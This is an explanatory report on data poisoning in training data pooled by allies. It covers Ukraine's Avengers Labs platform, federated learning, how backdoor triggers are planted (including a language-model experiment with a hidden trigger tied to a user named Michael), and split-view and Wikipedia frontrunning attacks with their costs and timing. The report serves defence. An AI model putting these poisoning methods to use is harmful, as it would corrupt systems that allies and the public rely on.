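# Data poisoning in training data shared among allies, and the security protocols meant to limit it

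## Why allies pool training data, and how

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, with the aim of changing how the system behaves. Anyone who trains a system on data that other people collected runs some risk of it. Armed forces that fight side by side increasingly combine their records to improve one another's systems, as do banks that chase the same fraudsters and hospitals that treat the same diseases. A corrupted batch from one member can then reach the system that every member uses. The clearest examples are military, though much of the experimental evidence comes from banks and hospitals.

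### Learning from labelled examples

The systems at issue are models, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "tank". A model contains many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers start with labelled examples, which here are photographs that someone has already tagged with the right answer. The training program runs a photograph through the model, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times. Nobody specifies what a tank looks like, so the weights come to encode whatever pixel patterns go together with the label "tank", including patterns no human would have thought relevant.

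Training adjusts a model to match the labels, which are its only source of correct answers. If an annotator has marked several hundred trucks as tanks, the same adjustments that normally improve the model will push it towards calling such trucks tanks.

*A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) describes a small example from research on coalitions, a model that recognises traffic congestion in London. Its developers took still images of roads from Transport for London, and human annotators marked each scene as congested or not. The developers also cropped out logos and enlarged the collection with flipped and cropped copies. Even this model depended on the people who ran the cameras, those who chose the labels and those who edited the pictures.

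Allies want each other's data mainly because a model tends to do worse on inputs that don't resemble its training examples. In a peacekeeping operation, as Barclay and colleagues point out, American and British forces may occupy adjacent regions, so each collects images that the other lacks. Verma, Calo and colleagues make the same point with an electronic component in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019), a paper from a research programme sponsored by the US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence. Three sites measure the component's voltage and current under different conditions and fit three different curves, none of which matches its full behaviour.

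Training images need to vary in angle and date as well as place. Ruslan Prylypko, a Ukrainian specialist, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that a developer building an interceptor for Shahed drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different sides. Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, so a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington has cautioned, however, that Ukrainian data may be less useful in wars fought with other equipment, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026).

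### What sets an alliance apart

In this report, an alliance is a small set of named parties that agree to pool training data or train models together while keeping separate interests and secrets. The pool is their combined data or model updates. A contributor is a member that supplies some of it, and the curator is the party or service that accepts, stores and combines the contributions.

Pooling data among allies differs from the two kinds of machine learning most people have encountered. A company that gathers text from the open web takes it from millions of authors, most of whom it cannot identify and none of whom has promised it anything. A phone keyboard that learns from its users' typing draws on millions of devices that belong to one service, but each phone supplies very little data, and the company can throw out thousands of odd-looking contributions while losing almost nothing.

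Allies know who the other contributors are, so they can sign agreements, ask questions and hold a contributor responsible afterwards. But each ally supplies a large part of the pooled data, so excluding one would mean losing much of that data and probably doing even greater harm to diplomatic relations. Each ally also has secrets that may stop the others from looking closely at what it sends.

In a hypothetical alliance of five members, each contributing 20,000 labelled images of vehicles, a single corrupted member would control a fifth of the training data, compared with a millionth for a single corrupted phone among a million contributing equally.

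### Sending the data, or sending the model

In the simplest arrangement, which Verma and colleagues call the data sharing mode, every ally sends its data to one trainer. In their running example, the United States trains a common model for itself, the United Kingdom and a fictional country called Kish, and would receive 100,000 images. The trainer must first reconcile differences in the data, since partners may store pictures at different resolutions or use different names for the same vehicle. But once the data is in one place, one member's records may fill gaps in another's, and the trainer can inspect the files directly.

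Allies often cannot or will not pool their training data. Barclay and colleagues point out that large image collections are hard to send over slow satellite links, that very sharp images may reveal how good a country's sensors are, and that an image can also reveal where the camera was.

In federated learning, members keep their raw data and send only model updates. (This is the usual sense of the term; Verma and colleagues use it more broadly, for both modes.) In a typical round, each member trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages the weights into one model and returns it for the next round. Plain averaging requires every member to use the same model design and stay synchronized. For partners that cannot stay synchronized, Verma and colleagues propose that each site finish training on all its data, with the averaging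 done in rotation.

Before any of this, the server in their design collects statistics about each member's data. It then sends back rules for converting file formats and renaming labels, so that members train on comparable data.

Averaging can also fail when no one is acting maliciously. When Verma and colleagues naively combined the three curves for the electronic component, the result fitted the true curve badly. Two remedies worked reasonably well: using each site's model only under the conditions that the site had measured, or letting the sites exchange a small portion of their data. Sites may therefore keep most of their data at home rather than all of it. Keeping data at home also limits what the curator can check, because a curator who receives only model weights cannot inspect the images for mislabelled trucks.

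### Training on the owner's platform

In a third arrangement, the data stay with their owner, and partners bring their models to the data. The most prominent example is in Ukraine. Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that on 12 March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that allies could train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data through a platform that would not give away sensitive material. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, described millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

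The platform is called Avengers Labs, or Avengers AI Labs in British documents. By August the collection held 5 million annotated frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers Labs platform*. Most come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The ministry had already trained its own detection system on these frames. That system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's count, detects 70% of enemy targets in real time.

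On 24 August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes Britain as the first international partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform, whose data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

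A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Livingstone notes that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had not opened the training infrastructure itself. DroneXL (2026) dates a similar data partnership with Germany to April. Denmark signed an access agreement in November, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*.

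The best public description of how a company uses the platform comes from a New York Times article, which UNIAN summarised in *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*. The developer first decides what the weapon should recognise and picks a matching set of thousands or tens of thousands of images, for example tanks in winter or trucks at night. The model then trains in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on an encrypted cloud service outside Ukraine. The company never has direct access to the footage. Once the model produces few enough false alarms and misses in the sandbox, the company can load it onto a drone. In return for the data, which are free, the company gives the Ukrainian army licences for the software it develops. (UNIAN writes of 5 million videos where the ministry counts frames. The difference is large, since one video contains many frames,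 and the ministry is the more direct source.)

Nearly everything the two governments have published about safeguards concerns secrecy. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect troops who are still fighting. Companies cannot download the dataset. British firms gain access only after Ukrainian export-control procedures, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia and must not be under sanctions.

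The legal basis is Cabinet Resolution No. 310, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. The resolution forbids direct access that would let a user extract or copy the content. Each access agreement must also settle confidentiality, liability for breaches and how the ministry will monitor compliance. In the *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) that set up the August partnership, the two governments promise "trusted safeguards on data, IP and export controls" and "joint assurance". The declaration gives no detail of either and creates no legal obligations.

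None of these published terms describes a check that the labels are right, or that nobody has altered the frames since a drone recorded them. Such checks may well exist, and a ministry at war has good reason to keep them secret. Ukraine also has a strong motive to keep the data accurate, because it relies on the same data for its own targeting. But a British company cannot inspect the footage and has no published assurance that it is sound. The sandbox test helps only in part, because a consistent error in the labels would affect both training and testing if the test images come from the same collection.

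The partners bear most of the risk in this arrangement, because they train their models on Ukraine's data but, under the published terms, add nothing to Ukraine's dataset. A dishonest company would therefore have no obvious way to corrupt the dataset, but any corruption already in it could reach every firm that trains on the affected images. Ukraine also bears some risk, because its army receives licences for software that the partners wrote. That risk could grow if the co-developed models and synthetic data mentioned in the British declaration lead to contributions from both sides.

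### When accepting a partner's data pays

Whatever the arrangement, each member has to decide whether the others' data will make its model better or worse. Verma and colleagues give a condition for this. They start from an earlier analysis that treats learning as a version of the coupon collector's problem, a classic puzzle about how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. Each record shows the model one pairing of an input with an output. A fraction ν of the records, the noise rate, shows a pairing that does not exist in reality. With Q distinct records, the model's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) is approximately

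p = 1 − C₀ · e^(−2Q(1−ν))

and its recall (the share of real targets that it finds) is at most

1 − C₁ · e^(−Q(1−ν))

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the subject matter. The amount of data and the noise rate enter both formulas only through the product Q(1−ν), which is simply the number of good records. Writing "o" for a member's old data and "n" for the new, combined set, the member gains from sharing when

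Q_n(1 − ν_n) > Q_o(1 − ν_o)

The combined set must contain more good records than the member had alone. Duplicates do not count, so a partner who photographed the same vehicles from the same spot adds nothing to Q. If the partner's only new records are wrong, accepting them brings no benefit.

In the five-member illustration, suppose 2% of one member's 20,000 image records are wrong. The five members contribute 100,000 records in total, and 80,000 remain after the curator removes duplicates. The other members have been less careful, so 5% of the combined set is wrong.

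| Illustration | Distinct records | Noise rate | Good records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's own data | 20,000 | 2% | 19,600 |
| The pool | 80,000 | 5% | 76,000 |
| The pool, with 250 good records replaced by poisoned ones | 80,000 | 5.3% | 75,750 |

The pool is noisier than the member's own data, but it is a much better choice because it has almost four times as many good records. This strong argument is the one usually made for pooling data.

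If one contributor replaces 250 good records with poisoned ones, the count of good records falls from 76,000 to 75,750, and the pool still passes the rule by a wide margin. In some experiments on language models, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. If the contributor adds the 250 to its honest records instead, the count of good records does not fall. Taken literally, the rule would reject the pool only after 56,400 good records had gone bad, about 70% of the total. The formulas would stop applying long before that, because they hold only for small noise rates, as Verma and colleagues note.

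The rule misses the attack because it treats all errors as accidental. One annotator mistakes a truck for a tank, another mistakes a tank for a tractor, and across tens of thousands of records these accidental errors pull the model's weights in different directions and largely cancel out. An attacker chooses the errors and can make all 250 pull the weights in the same direction. Verma and colleagues do warn of partners who introduce bad data on purpose, and they propose that a curator accept only data above set thresholds of quality and value, but their inequality counts a deliberately misleading record as one more accidental mistake.

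## What counts as poisoning

A poisoned training record can be identical to one that contains an honest mistake. They differ in intent, which *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) treats as part of the definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that the attacker inserts or modifies records at the training stage, before anyone uses the model.

Poisoning has three parts: somebody intends to change the model's behaviour, they corrupt the data before or during training, and the trained model behaves differently as a result. If the model behaves as it would have without the corruption, the attempt has failed.

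### Error, bias, drift and attacks on a finished model

Unlike poisoning, noise is unintentional. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes it as features or labels measured or entered wrongly, usually at random and without malice.

Statistical bias and random noise both lack the intent behind poisoning, but bias is closer to poisoning in its effect on a model. Its errors all lean the same way, so they do not balance out as random ones do, according to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners. If every member of an alliance photographs vehicles only by day, a model trained on those photographs may fail at night even if every image and label is right.

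Data drift happens when the inputs to a model in use stop resembling its training data. One cause is the cages that Russian crews weld onto their tanks, which change how the tanks look. The old data are still accurate but out of date. Engineers respond by retraining on newer data, which gives an attacker a chance to pass off poisoned data as evidence of a real change.

Poisoning alters training data to change a model's weights, and every copy of the model carries the change. Evasion attacks and prompt injection are not poisoning, because they leave the training data and weights alone. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model, for instance by changing a stop sign slightly so that a car's software reads it as a speed limit sign. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will later process, such as a web page. The effect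 of either attack ends when the altered input is gone.

Usage varies on whether poisoning must involve training data. Hershkovitz also counts corrupted documents that a finished system looks up while answering a question as poisoning. Those documents poison the model in the strict sense only if someone later trains on them.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking real messages, which gives users a reason to switch a filter off. Such attacks are usually easy to notice because accuracy and other standard measures drop sharply.

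A targeted attack makes a model produce a chosen error on chosen inputs without affecting how it handles others. Hershkovitz imagines a secure building where the face-recognition system was trained on subtly altered photographs of one insider, who can then walk in undetected. The target can also be a whole group, such as every vehicle of one type.

A backdoor causes an error only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that worked normally until a special sticker appeared on a stop sign, which it then identified as a speed limit sign. The attacker has to both corrupt the training and put the sticker on the sign. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

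An attacker can also create a false link between a natural attribute and a label. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and kept the label "cat", which was still correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to label it "cat". An attacker can add a hat deliberately to trigger this error, but hats also occur in ordinary photographs, so the model can make the same error without further action by the attacker. For a military model, the attribute might be snow, mud or a common type of camouflage net.

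### How the attacker does it

An attacker can achieve these aims in several ways. Suppose one member of the hypothetical alliance of five wants the shared model to mistake a certain tank for a truck.

| Means (illustration) | What the member does | What a person checking its images would find |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Labels 250 of its photographs of the tank as trucks | Tanks labelled as trucks |
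| Altered inputs, correct labels | Retouches photographs of trucks so that, inside the model, they resemble the tank | Trucks labelled as trucks |
| Added records | Adds 250 fabricated images to its 20,000 honest ones | 250 extra images, perhaps quite realistic |
| Corrupted model updates | Alters the weights that it sends in federated learning | Nothing wrong |

Attacks that keep the labels correct typically need more poisoned records, according to NIST, but they work where the attacker has no control over labelling. For example, some malware-sharing services accept files from anyone, and antivirus software labels them. Similarly, if an alliance's curator relabelled every image, this would correct the labels on mislabelled tanks but would not remove the retouched images of trucks.

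NIST and Hershkovitz both put corrupted updates in a separate category, model poisoning, because the attacker changes the weights directly. The distinction matters less to an alliance that uses federated learning, since its members pool updates instead of data. A dishonest member could alter the weights directly, or it could corrupt its own images and then train on them as agreed. The curator would receive a set of weights in either case.

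### How training picks up a backdoor

Now suppose the member wants only marked tanks to pass as trucks. It takes 250 photographs of tanks, adds a small white square to each hull and changes the labels to "truck".

When the training program reaches one of these photographs, the model's output is probably "tank". The label is "truck", so the error is large, and the program adjusts the weights to make "truck" more likely for this image. The adjustment affects the weights that respond to anything in the picture, including the turret, the tracks, the gun barrel and the white square.

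The program then moves on to the thousands of correctly labeled photographs of tanks. Training on them returns the weights for turrets and tracks to where they were, but doesn't change the weights for the white square, because none of these photographs contains one. With each pass through the data, the connection between the square and "truck" grows until it outweighs the turret and everything else. The finished model identifies tanks correctly unless someone has painted a white square on them.

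The correctly labelled photographs are therefore part of what makes the attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this with handwritten digits in *Homeopathic Learning*. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of those four digits, the model classified only 9.8% of them as 7. The shapes of the digits 0 to 4 predicted the label as well as the patch did, so training did little to connect the patch with the label. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised the figure to 60.5%, and the model almost never mistook unpatched digits for a 7.

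Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In a stripped-down version, let *a* be the weight that training gives to the task itself (here, the shapes of the digits 0 to 4) and *b* the weight it gives to the trigger. A score of 1 means the behaviour that the attacker wants, and 0 means normal behaviour. The poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, and the clean ones contain only the task:

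poisoned examples: a + b = 1

clean examples: a = 0

The poisoned examples alone determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training on them alone tends to associate the behavior with the task. Adding the clean examples forces *a* to zero, so *b* must be 1.

The same thing happened with a language model. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

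This is a problem for a curator who tests each new batch separately before admitting it. A batch that contains only marked tanks might have little effect in a trial, but then take effect when combined with the other members' honest tanks, which would supply the contrast. The clean data do have to resemble the poisoned data, because unrelated examples did not produce the effect in these experiments.

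### Why an accuracy test misses it

Khaddaj and colleagues define a successful backdoor by two conditions. Write Perf(A → B) for the performance of a model that trains on A and takes its test on B. Let S be the clean training set, S* the same set after poisoning, T a set of ordinary test images, and τ(T) those images with the trigger added and the attacker's label attached. The attacker wants

Perf(S* → τ(T)) to be high, and

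Perf(S* → T) ≈ Perf(S → T).

An ordinary accuracy test measures only how the model performs on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker has designed the poisoning to leave that performance unchanged. The network that Gu and colleagues trained performed as well as the best available models on the user's own validation images. To measure how a model behaves when the trigger is present, a tester would need to know the trigger or find it by chance.

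Testing on images from the pool itself can favour a model with the backdoor over a sound one. In the five-member illustration, suppose the curator sets aside a random tenth of the 100,000 images for testing. About 25 of the 250 marked tanks would be among them, still labelled as trucks. A model with the backdoor would also classify these tanks as trucks, so it would score slightly higher than a sound model.

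Further training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US traffic sign detector for another task, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average. An ally that adapts a shared model to its own needs may therefore inherit the backdoor.

### Four hard cases

A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. They argue that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Establishing intent therefore requires evidence from outside the images. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), who design methods for tracing poison to its contributor, warn in *UTrace* that a false accusation could have legal consequences for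 an innocent data owner.

**An ally unknowingly photographs enemy decoys.** The enemy parks inflatable tanks in a field, and the ally labels the photographs "tank" in good faith. If the enemy only meant to draw fire, this is not poisoning, and the bad training data are a side effect of the decoys. If the enemy placed the decoys because it expected the photographs to reach a training set, the enemy has poisoned the data, even though it never touched a file. Hershkovitz describes a parallel with text, in which a foreign actor seeds online forums for months because analysts will later collect the posts. The enemy's intent doesn't change the effect on the model, because the images and labels are the same either way.

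**An ally labels vehicles by its own doctrine.** One army's "tank" may be another's "infantry fighting vehicle". This is not poisoning, because the labels are correct by the ally's own standard and the ally does not intend to distort the model. The ally applied the labels, but the curator shares the blame for failing to reconcile the categories. The mismatch can still do more harm than a small attack, because it affects every such vehicle in the ally's 20,000 images. The model may also learn to associate the ally's labels with its terrain or camera, if these help predict which label will appear. It might then call the same vehicle a tank in the desert and something else in a forest.

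**An ally withholds its best data.** An ally may choose to keep good images back for secrecy. This may breach its agreement, but it does not corrupt the training data. The model will be weaker on whatever is missing, much as if the ally had never collected those images. A harder case is an ally that selects what to send in order to mislead. Suppose it sends only snowy pictures of tanks and only summer pictures of trucks. Every record is genuine, but the selection teaches the model a false link between snow and tanks. NIST's wording refers to inserting or modifying samples, so it does not clearly cover this case. Hershkovitz's broader term "manipulation" does, and that seems the better reading, because the ally has deliberately shaped the training data to produce a wrong answer.

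**An ally alters images to hide its sensor's quality.** The ally blurs its pictures before sending them. It has changed training data deliberately, but only to protect a secret, so this is not poisoning either. The blur may only remove detail. But if most of the pool's pictures of one vehicle come from this ally, the blur may become a cue for that vehicle, as the hats did for cats. An enemy who discovered the link could exploit it without having corrupted anything. If the ally tells the curator about the blurring, the curator could reduce the risk by blurring some of the other members' images in the same way. If it says nothing and the alteration is found later, its allies may well suspect an attack.

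### Gradual change and sudden change

Because intent is so hard to observe, operators can try to infer it from how quickly a model's inputs or performance change. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly. The rule is reasonable for crude sabotage, and NSA states it only as a likelihood.

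Innocent changes can be abrupt, however. NSA itself lists a data feed's switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and such a switch can happen overnight. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of a sensor that suddenly breaks. An alliance would see similar jumps whenever a new member joined or an existing one replaced its cameras.

An attacker can also introduce a malicious change gradually. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines detectors that predict readings, such as the water level in a tank, and raise an alarm when the real readings stay too far from the prediction. Because plants change with age, engineers periodically retrain the detector, using only data that set off no alarm. The attacker feeds in false readings that are too slightly off to trigger the alarm. Retraining on them shifts the detector's predictions a little,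 so the next false readings can be slightly further off. Eventually, a reading that would have set off the alarm at the start no longer does.

This method has limits. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on artificial signals with an alarm threshold of 0.2. The attacker could gradually work up to false signals with an amplitude of 0.4, and the number of poisoned samples needed rose in proportion to the size of the attack. Beyond 0.4, either the poison set off the alarm or the detector began raising alarms on clean validation data. A curator can therefore compare new data with a trusted older sample as well as with last month's. But the comparison will also flag real changes, and if everything unfamiliar is rejected, the model will fall out of date as the war changes.

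Korycki and Krawczyk conclude that existing drift detectors cannot tell real drift from adversarial drift, because they measure how far the data have moved without analysing what the new data contain. An attacker can also exploit real drift by feeding in contrary examples that slow the model's adaptation. The detector they propose was more robust in their experiments, but they expect poisoned records to be a small portion of incoming data. That may not hold in an alliance of five, where a single member may supply a fifth of the data.

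A dormant backdoor defeats the rule more completely, because it causes no observable change until the trigger appears. Even then, if 5 vehicles in every 1,000 carry the white square, the model's overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, although it misses exactly the vehicles the enemy wanted to hide. Hershkovitz expects attackers to choose triggers that appear only in a crisis, such as a marking that enemy vehicles never carry in peacetime. Weather, terrain and equipment may all be changing then, so operators could easily mistake the failures for ordinary drift.

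## Where poison enters a shared pool

A training record goes through many steps before it reaches a model, and someone could corrupt it at any of them. In the five-member illustration, a drone films a tank, an operator saves a frame, a contractor labels it, a server stores it and the member sends it to the curator. The curator resizes the picture and adds it to 99,999 others. Another member may copy a picture from a website instead of using a drone.

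| Who corrupts the record (illustration) | Access needed | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy who stages what sensors see | Ground that the drone will fly over | The member that flew the drone |
| Someone who controls a public source | Ownership of a website that a member copies from, or an account on it | The member that copied the picture |
| An annotator or contractor | Permission to label or edit a member's images | The member that hired them |
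| An intruder in storage or transit | A way into a server or a network link | The member that supplied the file |
| An intruder or spy inside a member | Control of the systems or staff that prepare its contribution | That member |
| A member acting in bad faith | Only its normal rights | That member |
| The curator, or someone who works there | Only its normal rights | Whichever member's records it changed |

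In every row, the poison appears to come from a member, but that member is the attacker only if it acted in bad faith. Tracing poison to a contributor may therefore lead to an ally that has done nothing wrong.

### Inside the alliance

Staging a scene takes equipment and a good guess about where the drones will fly, but no access to a computer. The cost per image can be low, since ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second yields 250 pictures of one decoy. But a curator who removes near-duplicates would keep only a few of them.

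Annotators can do harm through their ordinary work. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Much of that may be carelessness, but it makes a malicious annotator harder to detect. Hershkovitz infers that coordinated annotators making up 3% to 5% of the workforce could change a model's behaviour, though the marketplace research did not test this. Vetted staff who label military footage are probably more careful, but there are fewer of them, so one person might label every picture of a particular vehicle.

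Files are vulnerable again when software crops, resizes or otherwise standardises them. Files are supposed to change at this stage, so an intruder who alters the processing script can hide poison among the legitimate changes. The NSA recommends storing each permanently altered version as a new entry, with a note of what changed. A member's digital signature would expose tampering after signing, but not a false label that the member signed in good faith. Hershkovitz also counts AI agents as potential insiders, because organisations now give some of them standing access to internal data. An attacker who took over such an agent could control what it collects and leaves out.

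A curator would struggle to tell a dishonest member from one whose systems an intruder controls, since both send well-formed files through the usual channel with valid credentials. The difference matters because the victim of an intrusion needs help, while a dishonest ally may have to leave the pool.

In a distributed backdoor attack on federated learning, several corrupted participants each train on only a fragment of the trigger, so no single update looks suspicious. The full backdoor forms when the server combines the updates. An attacker might manage this in a small alliance by corrupting one contractor that prepares data for several members.

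The curator has the widest access. It handles every member's records, decides which to reject and may choose the test images. It could also give different members different versions of the pool, which they would discover only by comparing copies.

### Replacing what a web address points to

An attacker can cheaply get poisoned data into a shared pool through the public web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an outsider with little money could get chosen content into widely used training sets.

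Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, for reasons of copyright, privacy and storage cost. Anyone who wants to train on such a collection downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, someone else can take over the name and put a different picture at the old address. The list and captions stay the same, but everyone who downloads the collection from then on receives the new picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

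"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates the cost of buying expired domains to poison LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which are lists of roughly 400 million and 750 million captioned images. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for $60 a year to control 0.01% of either collection, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M. The NSA repeats the range of $60 to $1,000 in its guidance and calls the attack a viable threat.

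The attack can work even though the attacker cannot change the captions. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M with poisoned ones and left the captions alone. The model they trained on it misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests that arrived. More than 800 downloads of the collections included requests to these domains, which an attacker could have owned instead.

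Researchers found no sign that anyone had already carried out such an attack. Millions of images in LAION-400M had changed since its release, but a check of a sample of a few thousand domains found nothing malicious. In a smaller collection, Conceptual Captions, one domain fitted the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for every image, and the downloading program discards any image that does not match. This stops the poisoning completely if the maintainer computed the hashes before the attack. Six of the collections in the study adopted this remedy.

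Rejecting every picture that no longer matches its original hash would discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million were presumably harmless, since websites often resize and re-encode pictures. A looser kind of hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes it.

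An alliance that stores its own files avoids the problem of expired domains. But members worried about secrecy may prefer a shared catalogue that points to files on their own servers. As with expired domains, a file that an inspector approved in March may then have changed by the time the training program fetches it in June.

### Editing just before the copy

Attackers can also exploit the way Wikipedia is copied. Wikipedia forbids automated copying of the live site but publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, which developers use for training. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. When Carlini and colleagues studied the program, it worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and make a false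 edit shortly before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

The attack works only if the edit arrives before the copy and nobody reverts it in between. For an attacker who makes one edit to each article, the share of false edits that get into the snapshot is

average over all articles of (1 − r) × c

where *r* is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the copy, and *c* is 1 if the edit arrives in time and 0 if it arrives too late. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the copy, but more likely to meet a volunteer first. Carlini and colleagues estimated both quantities from Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any edits, and chose cautious values where the copying time was uncertain. At the best timing, the result for English Wikipedia was 6.5%. Other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were easier to poison than the English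 one.

The 6.5% figure is the average chance that one well-timed edit survives into one snapshot, but people often quote it as a share of the encyclopedia. NSA writes that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", and Hershkovitz writes "at least 6.5%". To poison that share, an attacker would have to vandalise every article, and Wikipedia would block them long before they finished. An attacker who targets one article is much more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance and nobody locked the page, an attacker who tried at all 24 snapshots in a year would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

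Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place until the copying finished. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, random order would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made during that time. In the edit history, editors made about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day.

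Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the false edit. They work less well for obscure articles and for languages with few volunteers, and an edit that looks correct to a human reader may survive any waiting period.

An alliance that retrains its model on fixed dates faces a similar problem, because batches that arrive just before the deadline are likely to get the least scrutiny. The curator could hold every batch for a set period before training on it, but that would delay the newest pictures, which the alliance may need most when the enemy is changing its vehicles.

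### One source behind several members

Suppose three of the five members each buy 1,000 of their 20,000 images from the same vendor, which has labelled a certain tank as a truck. The other two members have no pictures of that tank. When the curator compares labels across the alliance, three members agree and none disagrees. The curator has counted one error three times, so it looks like independent confirmation. A defence that relies on most contributors being honest would not help, because all of them are honest.

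The curator could spot the overlap if the three members sent identical files. But members often crop, resize or rename their pictures first, and the NSA notes that near-duplicates are harder to find than exact ones. Members may also not know they share a source. Carlini and colleagues found that two smaller image collections, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, consist almost entirely of pictures from one larger list. Two members could each use one of these collections and believe in good faith that their data was independent.

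Developers of language models share sources on a much larger scale. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* examined 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023. At least 64% of them had trained on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A model can also be a shared source, and members who adapt the same public model may all inherit any backdoor in it. Hershkovitz describes attackers who upload tampered models under names almost identical to those of well-known models.

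Data from the open web usually has no trusted original to hash. Carlini and colleagues and the NSA therefore both suggest a consensus rule, under which a developer accepts a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker then has to corrupt many sites instead of one. But the rule assumes that the sites are independent, and one operator can run hundreds. An alliance would do better to count independent sources than websites or members, which would require each member to disclose where it bought or copied its data.

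### What is known about the Pravda network

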